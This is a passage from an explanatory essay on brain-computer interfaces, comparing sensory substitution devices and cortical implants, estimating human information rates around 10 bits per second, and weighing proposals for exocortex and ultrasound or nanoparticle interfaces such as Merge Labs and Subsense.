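These sensations are still crude. Kozai (2026), who studies brain electrodes, writes in *Aren't you worried about mind control?* that one electrode may produce buzzing, the next tapping, and another a feeling of cold, and that researchers can only find out by asking. He compares stimulation to putting a charge on all the wires in an office building. Lights flicker everywhere and everyone can tell there was a message, but it is too garbled to understand. Valle's results suggest this problem can be partly overcome, because participants could recognise edges and movement from the arrangement of the electrodes even when individual electrodes produced different sensations.

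### Turning images into sound

The vOICe converts images into sound. Its software scans the camera's view from left to right once a second, turning height into pitch and brightness into loudness. A bright line that slopes upwards becomes a rising tone. Beginners learned this mapping in the experiment by Kucinkas and colleagues. The software is free and runs on an ordinary phone.

The maker of The vOICe argues that it will probably beat Blindsight. He has an obvious interest in the outcome, and some of his evidence is poor, such as the fact that chatbots agree with him. Other parts of his case are strong. The vOICe needs no surgery, it runs on a phone that users can replace if it breaks, and people born blind can learn it. The white paper says that an earlier cortical implant, from the Dobelle Institute, failed beyond repair in all 16 recipients, one of whom later took up The vOICe.

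The argument about image quality is less certain. The white paper points out that every point in the picture has a definite pitch and time, whereas phosphenes are irregular and move with the eyes. But an orderly signal is useful only if the listener can separate its parts. The software sends 176 × 64 pixels, but its maker thinks the effective resolution is between 30 × 30 and 60 × 60.

The white paper also says an implant could show only lines and edges, because filling in a surface would need thousands of active electrodes and could cause a seizure. At 10 to 20 microamps each, 10,000 electrodes would deliver 100 to 200 milliamps in total. Fernández and colleagues saw no seizures when stimulating up to 16 electrodes at a time, but this is little evidence about the risk with 10,000. They agree that currents add up, and suggest that future implants may have to stimulate electrodes in turn.

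The white paper's figures for acuity, or sharpness of vision, are doubtful. It says that 20/160 to 20/240 "seems achievable" with a view 60 degrees wide. At that acuity, the smallest visible details are 8 to 12 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) across, compared with one arcminute for 20/20 vision. But if 176 columns of pixels cover 60 degrees, each is about 20 arcminutes wide, which corresponds to roughly 20/400. The vertical detail is coarser still. Zooming in would help, but would narrow the view.

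The figure of 20/400, the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness, has better support. In 2012, Ella Striem-Amit and colleagues found that people born blind could score better than this on a standard acuity test with The vOICe, though such a test doesn't show that they could cross a busy street.

The software's maker says that new users hear an annoying jumble of noise and need extensive training to get good results. He advises people to keep using a cane or guide dog, and acknowledges that nobody has firmly established the long-term benefit in daily life. The software has been installed more than 500,000 times on Android, but that figure doesn't measure how many people became good at using it.

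A learned channel can produce something like sight in some people, but not reliably. In *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training*, 18 blind people spent three months learning to recognise shapes through a touch device. All 18 had the same training, but only seven said they saw flashes of light that matched what they felt, and only those seven showed activity in the visual part of the brain.

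| System | Where the signal enters | What users can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight | Visual cortex | No published results in people | Not yet approved |
| ICVP | Visual cortex | See a crude pattern of spots | Can't read or recognise faces, and still need a cane or guide dog |
| Implant tested by Fernández and colleagues | Visual cortex | Recognise a few letters, and point to a white square on a screen in about five seconds | One person, in a laboratory |
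| PRIMA | Retina | Read letters and words | Needs surviving retinal cells and a working optic nerve |
| The vOICe | Ears | Reach for a mug, find a doorway, spot the stripes of a crossing | Long training, and sounds that can mask others |

The entries for The vOICe come from its maker and describe experienced users, while those for the cortical implants come from trials with very few people. Even so, no cortical implant has yet let a blind person do clearly more than they could with a phone and headphones. Many blind people can now also use apps that describe a scene aloud.

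### Information with no natural code

The touch implants worked quickly because they copied a code the brain already had. A touch on the index finger has its own place in the cortex, which researchers could find by asking participants what they felt. Beauchamp's traced letters also relied on a natural map, while The vOICe and visual braille relied on learning. The woman in the Fernández study needed both the natural map and learning.

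Most of what an AI system might tell a person doesn't correspond to any location on these maps. Suppose an AI system has to warn its user that clause 4 of a contract contradicts clause 9, and that the warning has a 70% chance of being right. Nobody knows of a pattern of stimulation that would make a person understand this.

An engineer could make stronger pressure on the fingertip mean more confidence. The user would then have to learn what the pressure meant, much as Dadarlat's monkeys had to learn their invented code, and the implant would lose the advantage it had in conveying touch. For a healthy person, a small motor pressing on the real fingertip would send the same signal. An engineer could also spell out the warning in phosphenes, but the user would read it far more slowly than on a screen.

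Implants keep their advantage when the information is about the body or the space around it and the normal sensory pathway is damaged. The clearest case is a paralysed person controlling a robot hand, since someone with healthy nerves could feel the robot's grip through a glove.

A natural code for abstract ideas may exist, but it would be much harder to find than one for touch, where Valle's team could build on years of research recording how the cortex responds when the skin is touched. Another method, which needs no theory, is to let users tune the stimulation themselves. In *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* (2025), three paralysed men did this, without knowing the settings, to create sensations that suited particular objects. They could do so because they remembered what objects feel like, but a user would have no memory of what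 an AI's confidence feels like to guide the tuning.

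## How much information people can take in and give out

People handle only about 10 bits per second in demanding tasks such as fast typing, competitive video games and memorising a pack of cards. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reaches that figure by comparing measurements from most of the past century, and estimates that the senses collect about a billion bits per second. If the 10-bit figure is right, a healthy person with a much faster link to an AI system would leave most of the link's capacity unused, whether it ran through the skin or the cortex.

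### Capacity, decodable information and use

Jiang places decodable neural information between interface capacity and the used information rate. This third quantity depends on how many different brain states the system can tell apart or produce. Engineers and journalists call all three "bandwidth."

Casey Harrell's speech implant takes 7.7 million voltage readings per second, but the words he produces with it carry fewer than 5 bits per second. Paradromics' figure from sheep, more than 200 bits per second, measures decodable information and falls between the two.

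Adding electrodes can make a decoder more accurate without increasing how much its user has to say. Jiang therefore expects large gains at first, when an implant bypasses a damaged pathway or reduces errors, and smaller gains once the limit is how quickly the user makes choices.

A slow message can still require a dense recording. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* compares this to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. Angle runs Paradromics, which promotes dense recording, but he is right about this. The low rate at which people use information doesn't justify building implants with few electrodes, though it is a reason to doubt that a thousand times more electrodes would make anyone a thousand times faster.

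### Where the 10 bits come from

Zheng and Meister start with an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or two words per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, well below the 5 bits of a random keystroke on a 32-key keyboard. The sum is therefore:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

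Small differences in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count, because they don't change the text. The typist also relies on English being predictable and slows down sharply when copying random letters.

The typist's fingers might be the bottleneck, so Zheng and Meister also use contests that separate looking from moving. In 2023 Tommy Cherry studied a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it in about seven more seconds. A cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion inspected a shuffled pack of cards for 12.74 seconds and recalled the order after a five-minute wait. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the champion took in about 226 bits, or 17.7 bits per second.

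Laboratory tests give similar results. In the 1950s, psychologists asked people to press the key that matched whichever lamp lit up. Each doubling of the number of lamps added one bit of information and about a fifth of a second to the response time, a rate of about 5 bits per second.

In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister concluded that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck. The contests support him, although they also require people to remember what they saw, so memory may be slowing them down. In a 1956 experiment that relied less on memory, people saw drawings of 16 objects for half a second, and most could name two. If each name is a choice among 1,000 common nouns, it carries 10 bits, so two names in half a second come to 40 bits per second, though such a short burst is poor evidence of the rate anyone could sustain.

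Some of Zheng and Meister's other figures look wrong. They put top Tetris players at about 7 bits per second, but they also allow up to 36 placements for a piece and three or four pieces per second, which would give an upper limit of 16 to 21 bits per second. They estimate 28 to 45 bits per second for reading by assuming that readers take in seven to nine new letters each time their eyes pause, which would mean reading 336 to 540 words per minute. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an average of 238 words per minute for non-fiction, or about 20 bits per second.

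These corrections don't make much difference. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the usual range as 5 to 20 bits per second, which is safer to rely on than the round figure of 10.

### Why estimates for speech range from 13 to 39

A comfortable pace for a spoken presentation in English is 160 words per minute, or 13 bits per second at five characters per word and one bit per character. But an analysis of recordings in 17 languages, which multiplied the speed of speech by the information in each syllable, produced an estimate of 39 bits per second. It also found that faster languages carry less information per syllable.

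The two figures differ mainly in how much they account for the predictability of language. After "thank you very", an English speaker can guess "much", so the word adds almost no information. The figure of 13 assumes one bit per character, which accounts for this predictability, but the estimate of 39 misses much of it. Zheng and Meister note that the researchers behind the higher estimate acknowledged that the true rate was lower. For comparisons with typing and implants, 13 is fairer because those rates use the same assumption about English.

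Musk's claim that people average less than one bit per second over a whole day also holds under that assumption. At 5 bits per word instead of 10, someone who speaks 15,000 words a day averages 0.9 bits per second, down from 1.7.

### What the senses can carry

The eye's capacity is easier to estimate than that of the other senses. A cone, the type of cell that handles daylight vision, can produce about 100 distinguishable signal levels and switch between them about 20 times per second. From this, Zheng and Meister calculate a capacity of about 270 bits per second for each cone. With six million cones, one eye could collect 1.6 billion bits per second.

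The retina compresses this signal before sending it to the brain. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. A strong stimulus can make them fire at an average of 50 impulses per second, and each impulse carries about 2 bits:

1,000,000 fibres × 50 impulses per second × 2 bits per impulse = 100 million bits per second

This is an upper limit. Xie and Alanwar cite another estimate for humans of about 10 million, scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas. Even that is higher than Musk's recent guess of one or a few megabits for all human input.

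Meister's "largest unexplained number" is the ratio between the billion bits a second that the senses collect and the 10 that people use. Part of it is easy to explain, because the billion is a capacity and real scenes don't use all of the eye's capacity, since neighbouring points usually look alike. But even with the lower estimate for the optic nerve, the brain would discard about a million bits for each one it used.

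Estimates of how much information the ear takes in range from 8,000 bits per second, in work from the 1950s, to 100,000, in a table from the 1980s. The same table lists a million for touch, and Xie and Alanwar report that nobody has produced a modern total to replace it. Researchers have measured parts of the touch system. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 touch-sensitive units, and when the skin meets an object, each unit conveys at most about one bit on the direction of a force or the curve of a surface. If every unit carried different information, one contact could deliver 17,000 bits, but neighbouring units must carry much the same information.

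Braille is a better guide to how much a person could learn to understand through the skin, which a capacity of this kind doesn't show. Someone who reads Braille at 100 words per minute takes in about 8 bits per second. Geldard's vibrating code was about twice as fast as Morse, so it would deliver about 3 bits per second if a Morse operator receives 20 words per minute.

### Implants in the same units

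The handwriting implant's 90 characters per minute come to 1.5 bits per second. The 2023 speech implant that produced 62 words per minute comes to 5.2 bits per second, but about 24% of its words were wrong. Counting only the correct words reduces the rate to 3.9. Harrell's 56 words per minute in conversation come to 4.7 bits per second, without adjusting for errors.

Published bit rates for brain-computer interfaces often look better than this because engineers calculate them differently. As Arslan and Sinha (2023), in *Information Transfer Rate in BCIs*, explain, the usual formula assumes that the user chooses among *M* equally likely options and that the system identifies the right one with probability *P*. The number of bits per choice is then:

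log₂ *M* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*)/(*M* − 1)]

With no errors, this is simply log₂ *M*. A choice among 40 characters would carry 5.3 bits.

One system read brain waves through the scalp while people looked at flickering characters. With 40 characters to choose from, it reached 325 bits per minute, or 5.4 per second. This is equivalent to only 61 correct characters per minute, which would carry about one bit per second in ordinary English, so the system isn't several times faster than the handwriting implant despite its higher bit rate. The formula for that rate assumes people use all characters equally often, but Arslan and Sinha point out that they don't when spelling.

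Pointing requires a different measure, in which hitting a small, distant target counts for more bits than hitting a large, near one. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found rates of 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for a mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 for Brainfingers, an interface that doesn't require surgery.

The table lists capacity separately from use. The rates of use are rough, partly because pointing, reading and recognising shapes can't be measured in exactly the same units.

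| Path | Capacity | Used rate, in bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | About 1 million bits per second (1980s estimate) | 8 for Braille at 100 words per minute |
| Ear | 8,000 to 100,000 bits per second | 13 for speech at 160 words per minute |
| Eye | 10 million to 100 million bits per second in the optic nerve | 20 for reading at 238 words per minute |
| Voice | About 5,000 to 24,000 bits per second for clear speech on a phone | 13 at 160 words per minute |
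| Hand | No reliable estimate | 10 for expert typing, 5 to 6 for a mouse |
| Implant that reads from the cortex | 7.7 million voltage readings per second (Harrell) | 1.5 for handwriting, just under 5 for speech |
| Implant that writes to the visual cortex | No reliable estimate | About 0.5 for traced shapes |

The used rates for speech cover only the words. A phone call also conveys who is speaking and their mood. This information takes up some of the extra capacity and may matter a great deal to the listener.

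### What a skin channel has to compete with

A new signal on the skin competes with sight and hearing, which people have used for language for years. Suppose a wristband let its wearer identify 14 household sounds perfectly. Each sound would carry log₂ 14 ≈ 3.8 bits, so with a new sound every 10 seconds, the wearer would receive about 0.4 bits per second. A deaf person might have no other way to get that information, but someone at a screen can read a ten-word sentence, which carries about 50 bits, in two and a half seconds, or about 20 bits per second.

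Eagleman replies that the skin is mostly idle, so any information it carries is a bonus. The brain's limited ability to handle several streams at once weakens this argument. When people have to respond to two signals in quick succession, their second response is delayed, an effect psychologists call the psychological refractory period. Similarly, guests at a party hear many conversations but follow only one. A stream of data on the wrist might therefore slow down someone's reading instead of adding to the information they take in.

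The skin seems better suited to simple warnings. A buzz that means "check this figure" carries at most one bit, but it could stop someone from approving a payment to the wrong account.

### When an implant speeds up expression

Harrell's muscles were clearly what limited him, since he was about nine times faster with the implant than with his head-controlled mouse. A healthy person who can already talk has much less to gain.

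Zheng and Meister predict that, with a Neuralink implant, Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so he could just use a telephone. They call the belief that people think far more than they can express "the Musk illusion". A person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, which can feel like being able to have them all at once. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who did not take part in the work, told Scientific American that neural engineering may never be able to bypass this limit.

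Their argument fits expert typists better than ordinary ones. According to The New York Times (2024), 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study typed at an average of 51 words per minute, or 4.3 bits per second. That is a third of the rate of speech, so typing does slow most people down when they copy a text, but they can avoid this without surgery by dictating.

Composing is different because the writer has to decide what to say. At 51 words per minute, a person would write more than 3,000 words an hour. Few people compose that quickly for long, so the keyboard is idle for most of the hour. A faster output channel would save some typing time but wouldn't shorten the time spent thinking.

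### Movement that people don't consciously control

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, thinks the figure of 10 bits leaves out most of what the nervous system does. He told The New York Times that people also use unconscious signals to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Xie and Alanwar describe a 2025 comment in which he and Pruszynski argued that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought, but that unconscious control of movement accounts for most of the information a person handles.

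Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing, but their main example is about how the brain adapts to its surroundings, not how much information someone uses to stay upright on a moving bus. They consider kittens raised among vertical stripes. If a kitten's brain learned that lines always fall within a 40-degree range instead of the full 180 degrees, it would gain log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This suggests that the brain can adapt to its surroundings without absorbing much information.

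Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* tries to put a number on movement. It divides the body into 14 major joint groups with 10 possible positions each, and records their positions 10 times per second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 = 465 bits per second

This rate would be needed to describe a body whose joints all moved independently and could jump to any position every tenth of a second. Real bodies are more predictable. If each joint group could only stay where it was or move one position either way, the same calculation would give 222 bits per second. Walking is even more predictable because the joints move together. If a walker chose one of eight directions and one of four speeds every second, those choices would amount to 5 bits per second.

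Measured rates return to the usual range when people have to make deliberate, accurate movements. In experiments in the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Fitts had people move their forearms between small targets as fast as they could. Even well-practised participants reached only 10 to 12 bits per second.

Angle starts from the same 465 bits but uses them differently. He largely accepts the low rate for decisions, and concludes that the mind is a tighter limit than the body. This counts against Musk's plan, even though it comes from a company that makes implants.

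Sauerbrei is still right about the scope of the claim. Zheng and Meister count information that affects success at a task. If the task is to stay upright, automatic corrections affect success and should count. Fast interfaces could therefore be valuable for robotic limbs and exoskeletons, which have to work with a person's reflexes. But reflexes don't help anyone decide whether an AI system's plan is good. Sauerbrei called Zheng and Meister's argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

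### Completing a task and experiencing it

Zheng and Meister also question implants for blind and paralysed people. They argue that a computer could describe the important parts of a scene aloud, since nobody extracts more than about 10 bits per second from it. They say such a device was already practical in 2018. Similarly, a paralysed person who can speak could direct a robot with a few words, such as "sip beer", and leave the rest to it.

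They called retinal implants "altogether unsuccessful", but the PRIMA trial has since shown that a retinal implant can help people read.

Angle accepts that a spoken description is probably more useful than 100 spots of light, but he objects that completing a task isn't the same as experiencing it. He imagines a carnival game in which the player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each decision carries one bit of information. If a computer announced "cat" and a robot took the shot, the player would have made the same decision but missed the experience of playing.

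This is a good reason to restore sight and movement to people who have lost them, but a much weaker reason to use implants to keep up with AI, because a more vivid experience wouldn't necessarily help anyone make decisions faster.

Healthy people also benefit from having more information available than they can use at once, because they don't know beforehand which parts they will need. A driver checks the road, the mirrors and the speedometer in turn, and a narrator would have to guess which one the driver wanted next. Hearing a 500-word contract at 160 words per minute takes about three minutes, while someone looking at the page might find the price in a few seconds. So although people use information slowly, speech alone is not always enough. A screen works very well in this respect, and sighted people can use one without surgery.

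### Thoughts that never reach behaviour

Jiang raises the possibility that the brain contains plans or meanings that change much faster than people's behaviour, and that a better implant could read them. Tests of behaviour can't rule this out. Jiang regards the speed of these plans and meanings as an open question.

Even imagination appears slow when researchers can measure it. In the game of Twenty Questions, a player thinks of something and answers yes or no until the others identify it. Twenty answers carry at most 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million things, so a player who thinks of one in a few seconds does so at 10 bits per second or less. This estimate counts only the final choice, not any ideas the player considered and dropped.

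One of Jiang's reasons for doubt is the evolution of the brain. Mammals' brains vary several thousandfold in size, yet many of their rhythms run at similar speeds. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles help set this pace, because the brain's commands have to arrive when muscles can use them. Intentions that came thousands of times faster than the body can move would need very different timing. The argument is suggestive but incomplete, because a brain could also handle more thoughts in parallel. Meister told Scientific American that a thousand simultaneous thoughts at 10 bits per second each would greatly narrow the gap between the information rates of the senses and behaviour, though he believes people have only one thought at a time.

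Chess offers better evidence. A player who could examine many lines of play at once would have a huge advantage, which would show in better moves. Yet according to Zheng and Meister, even grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. If people have a much faster stream of conscious planning, they seem unable to use it even in chess, where it would help them win.

Researchers could test more directly whether people can think words faster than they can say them by using an implant that decodes inner speech. They could ask volunteers to silently say new sentences as quickly as possible, check the decoded words against the originals, and compare each volunteer's speed with their fastest speech aloud. If the silent speech was faster, that would show that the physical act of speaking had limited their speed, at least for words they had already chosen.

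Even then, Jiang argues, users would have to confirm that the output matched what they meant to say. At a reading speed of 20 bits per second, a person would need 50 seconds to check each second of text from an implant sending 1,000 bits per second. At the megabit per second that Musk hopes for, checking one second of text would take almost 14 hours.

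## What only a cortical interface could add

The best case for implants starts from how slowly people use information. If they handle about 10 bits per second whether it arrives through the eyes, ears or skin, the bottleneck is somewhere in the brain, and no wearable device can widen it. The senses deliver only percepts, the things a person sees, hears or feels. A screen can show someone a fact, but it can't make them remember it or hold it in mind alongside ten others. A device in the cortex might change thinking itself by acting directly on memory, attention or planning.

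Brain implants can already affect mental abilities, though not always for the better. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom cites a study in which people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes deep in the brain did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, selective attention and verbal memory. Supporters hope that better implants could improve a healthy mind by extending working memory, letting people exchange wordless thoughts, or adding artificial cortex.

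### Extending working memory

Working memory holds the few items a person is using at the moment. To multiply 47 by 68 in your head, you might work out 47 × 8 = 376, keep that number in mind while you work out 47 × 60 = 2,820, and then add the two to get 3,196. Many people forget the 376 before they can add it, because most adults can hold only about four separate items at once.

An implant could in principle record the brain activity that goes with "376", store the pattern outside the brain, and stimulate the same cells to bring it back. Nobody has done this in the middle of a calculation. The nearest experiments involve the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that helps form new memories. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012), a paper on joining brains to machines and to each other, reported that research on artificial replacements for the hippocampus was already well under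 way.

In 2018 a team led by Robert Hampson tested such a device in people who already had electrodes in the hippocampus because of epilepsy. Participants saw an image and had to pick it out from several others after a delay. The team modelled the activity that went with each person's correct answers, then stimulated the hippocampus in that pattern while the person viewed a new image. Scores rose by about a third. The device helped people store what they had seen, which no wristband does, but it didn't increase the number of items they could think about at once.

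For the multiplication, the person can already write the 376 on a notepad and glance at it when needed. An implant would save the glance, but the number would still have to return to the same crowded working memory before the person could use it. Thinking about more items together would be a bigger gain. Four clauses of a contract form six pairs that might contradict each other, and eight clauses form 28. Storing the four extra clauses would still leave 22 extra pairs to compare, so this kind of extension needs more processing as well as more storage.

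### Exchanging thoughts that have no words

Sotala and Valpola suggest that a direct link between brains could carry tastes, images, whole episodes and abstract ideas much faster than words can. They imagine an economist linked to a physicist. A phenomenon in economics may resemble one in physics in a way that only someone who knows both fields deeply would notice. The two could explain their subjects to each other, but they would first have to know that the effort was worthwhile. With a link, the economist could draw on the physicist's knowledge without knowing beforehand which parts were useful.

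Researchers can already read some wordless content from the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) shows results from MindEye, a program that uses an MRI scan of someone's brain activity to reconstruct the picture they are looking at, such as a double-decker bus or a wading bird. The results are striking, but the person could have sent the same picture more accurately with a phone. Sending content into the brain is much harder, since stimulating the visual cortex still produces only spots of light and a few letters.

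Bostrom objects that brains have no standard format. Two computers can exchange a file because both store data in the same way, whereas each brain develops its own patterns as it learns. The activity that stands for "inflation" in the economist's brain is probably spread over many cells and tied to everything else the economist knows, so it might mean nothing if copied into the physicist's brain.

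Sotala and Valpola propose that people learn a standard interface, much as they learn a language. Learning it takes a long time, but strangers who have learned it can use it with each other at once. This could work for sensations. Two people could taste the same lemon while their devices recorded each brain's activity, and software could match the two patterns. Abstract ideas would be harder because people would lack the feedback that Benzon thinks they need to learn a signal.

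The economist may not need the physicist's brain, because a language model that has learned both subjects can look for the connection and describe it. The economist would then have to understand the description, which could take weeks if the physics is difficult. A link that delivered the physicist's knowledge faster wouldn't shorten that time unless it also added something that could do part of the understanding.

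### How artificial cortex might work

Sotala and Valpola propose an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that would work with it as closely as the brain's own parts work with each other and would do some of the user's thinking. This is much more ambitious than a faster connection to a chatbot, and it is the idea that best fits the hope of becoming one system with AI.

The proposal rests on a theory of attention called biased competition. Suppose someone glimpses an animal at dusk that could be a dog or a fox. Cells in the visual cortex support both interpretations, and the two compete. If the person also hears a bark, signals from the areas for hearing favour "dog", which starts to win. That interpretation then influences other areas, until most of the cortex represents the same animal. On this theory, attention results from many such contests, with no central controller.

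An exocortex could join these contests if it followed the same rules. It might have information that a neighbour's dog was loose, and send signals that tipped the balance towards "dog". The cortex would also have to be able to tip the balance in the exocortex. Neither could do so at first, because signals between them would have no meaning. They would acquire it through experience:

1. The person sees a dog, and the cortex and the exocortex each respond in their own way.
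2. Signals pass between them in both directions while this happens.
3. After many encounters with dogs, each learns which of its own states usually accompanies the other's signals.
4. A signal from one can then prompt the matching state in the other, even when the evidence is incomplete.

Sotala and Valpola expect this to take at least days, and more likely months or years, like learning a skill or recovering from a brain injury. They don't think the result would feel like anything in particular. People don't notice when a memory shifts from depending on the hippocampus to depending on the cortex, and they might not notice a shift to an exocortex either.

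An exocortex might also let a person follow more than one train of thought at a time. In the brain, two trains of thought would interfere with each other, partly because active cells suppress their neighbours. An artificial system could keep their activity separate and let both use the same memories. Meister objects to faster interfaces partly because people have only one thought at a time, so this possibility answers him more directly than adding electrodes would.

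The evidence for all this is indirect. Sotala and Valpola assume that the whole cortex uses variations of one basic method, so engineers wouldn't have to design a different artificial version for each area. They cite rewiring experiments in which an animal's auditory cortex came to respond to sight. They also cite an experiment in which researchers gave mice a gene for an extra light-sensitive pigment that their ancestors never had, and the mice learned to distinguish colours that ordinary mice can't. Makin and Krakauer's criticisms weaken the evidence from rewiring. The mouse experiment is better evidence that a brain can use a new input, but it doesn't show that a brain can work with an artificial partner.

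The nearest thing to a working exocortex that they describe is an experiment on rats with electrodes in both the motor cortex and the visual cortex. The rats learned to change activity in their motor cortex in response to signals that a computer sent to their visual cortex. This completed a loop between brain and computer, but the computer did none of the rats' thinking.

The assumption that scientists understand the cortex well enough to build a compatible partner for it is even harder to defend. AI systems have become extremely capable since 2012, but engineers didn't build them by copying the cortex, and nobody has shown that such a system can take part in biased competition with living cells. Direct tests aren't yet feasible, according to *Simulating neural integration*, a project at the MIT Media Lab. The project uses a language model as a stand-in for the brain because researchers can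 read and change its internal activity in ways they can't with a person.

### The number of connections

The corpus callosum joins the two halves of the brain with 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. Sotala and Valpola use it for comparison and think that joining minds would probably take at least millions of connections. In 2026, supporters of intelligence-raising implants were still using an estimate of a few hundred million.

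Current implants have roughly a thousand electrodes. Sotala and Valpola called the difference a matter of scaling up, and cited a 96-electrode array from 2006. Neuralink's first patient received a device with 1,024 electrodes in 2024, so the number had doubled a little over three times in 18 years. Reaching 200 million would take almost 18 more doublings, or about 90 years at the same pace. AI could speed this up greatly, and matching the corpus callosum may be unnecessary, since an exocortex could be useful long before it was as well connected to the brain as the two hemispheres are to each other. But even a million connections would be about a thousand times as many as implants have today.

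Heat and cabling also make it hard to add more electrodes. Suppose each of 200 million connections took 30,000 readings per second, as each of Casey Harrell's electrodes does, with 10 bits per reading. They would produce 60 trillion bits per second, while a low-power Bluetooth link like Neuralink's carries a few million at most. If the implant reported only whether a cell had fired in each thousandth of a second, the total would still be 200 billion bits per second.

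The electronics would also warm the brain. At a millionth of a watt per connection, they would use 200 watts, about ten times as much as the brain itself. The implant would probably need optical fibres, an outside power supply and a pump to move coolant between the skull and a radiator. Few healthy people would accept permanent cables and pipes in their heads, and regulators would have good reason to refuse to approve the implant.

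### What Merge Labs and Subsense propose instead

Merge Labs wants to reach many more neurons without putting electrodes into brain tissue. Its founders told Core Memory that they would start with ultrasound, which can travel many centimetres into the brain, while most electrodes reach only a few millimetres. They would also put proteins into neurons to make the cells' activity easier to detect with ultrasound. The company hasn't explained how it would deliver the proteins, though gene therapy is the likely method. Its first device might sit on the membrane covering the brain, and a later one might stay outside the head.

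Earlier research at Caltech, where Merge co-founder Mikhail Shapiro is a professor, shows that ultrasound can read some intentions. *Ultrasound enables less invasive brain-machine interfaces* describes a system that detected whether monkeys planned to move a hand or their eyes. The monkeys didn't have to move, because the system read the plan from an area at the back of the brain that helps prepare movements. The system could measure groups of as few as about 60 neurons.

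This kind of ultrasound detects changes in blood volume, which follow the activity of nearby neurons after a delay. The images can distinguish points about a tenth of a millimetre apart and arrive every 200 to 500 milliseconds, according to *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026). But blood responds so slowly that the useful time resolution is only one to two seconds. Someone reading at 238 words per minute reads four to eight words in that time, so an exocortex that relied on blood flow would keep offering help with phrases the reader had already finished.

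Merge's proteins might remove this delay if they respond quickly to a cell's activity. The company would also need a way to send signals into the brain. Ultrasound can influence brain activity, and in sonogenetics, researchers genetically alter cells so that ultrasound can control them. Neurotech Reports reported a rumour that Merge was working on this. Zhang says systems that use ultrasound to both read and influence the brain are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

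Core Memory reports that most of the technology in Merge's plan doesn't yet exist in a form suitable for a medical device. No current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take many years. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, which relays a report in Nature, says it will take decades. Both forecasts are uncertain because OpenAI expects AI to speed up the research.

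The skull is another obstacle because it distorts ultrasound. In June 2026 Aleph, a company developing its own ultrasound interface, published a detailed three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through an intact skull. This is progress towards a device that needs no surgery, but Aleph has yet to show that it can read brain activity through the skull. The company hopes to record a million points, each less than a millimetre across. That would cover far more of the brain than a thousand electrodes do, but each point could combine the activity of thousands of neurons.

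Subsense wants to deliver charged nanoparticles to the brain through a nasal spray like those used for allergies. The user would then wear a cap with magnetic coils that would use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Ray Kurzweil joined the company as an adviser in September 2026. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that Subsense had raised $27 million, was experimenting on mice, and showed visitors a non-working mock-up of the cap.

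Eagleman, who thinks healthy people won't have brain surgery to communicate faster, has discussed the idea with Subsense on his podcast. The background papers he lists include a 2025 study in which magnetoelectric nanoparticles, which turn a magnetic field into an electrical one, reduced movement problems in mice with a version of Parkinson's disease. This supports the idea that particles can stimulate a brain. But improving a mouse's movement is much less demanding than exchanging detailed signals with millions of chosen cells in a person, and neither company has shown a device that can do that.

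### Whether more cortex would mean better thinking

Bostrom doubts that an implant would make anyone much cleverer, even if engineers solved the connection problem. He points out that the eyes already send data to the brain at a high rate, and that a large part of the cortex interprets it. More data wouldn't speed up thinking unless the parts of the brain that interpret it also improved. A researcher interviewed by the University of Pennsylvania similarly observed that people can see and read text much faster than they can understand it.

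This objection is strong against a faster cable but weak against an exocortex, which adds some of the missing machinery. Bostrom anticipates that reply and argues that almost the whole brain takes part in making sense of information, so the upgrade would have to replace almost all of it. By then engineers would have built a human-level AI, and "a computer might as well have a metal casing as one of bone".

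If the goal is only to get difficult work done, Bostrom is right. An AI outside the head can compare the 28 pairs of clauses and report the contradiction in a sentence, without surgery. But people who want to merge with AI want the capable system to be part of a person, and a separate AI doesn't achieve that. His argument also leaves room for a partial exocortex that improves one ability, provided its results are hard to put into words. It might help an architect imagine a building from every side at once.

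In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, the neurologist Mijail Serruya (2026) points out that bonobos and humans have similar eyes, ears and hands, so information can enter and leave their brains at about the same rate. The two species think differently because their brains are organised differently. Humans have a more elaborate prefrontal cortex, a larger cerebellum and specialised circuits for language. Serruya concludes that even a perfect Neuralink implant would not make a bonobo think like a human.

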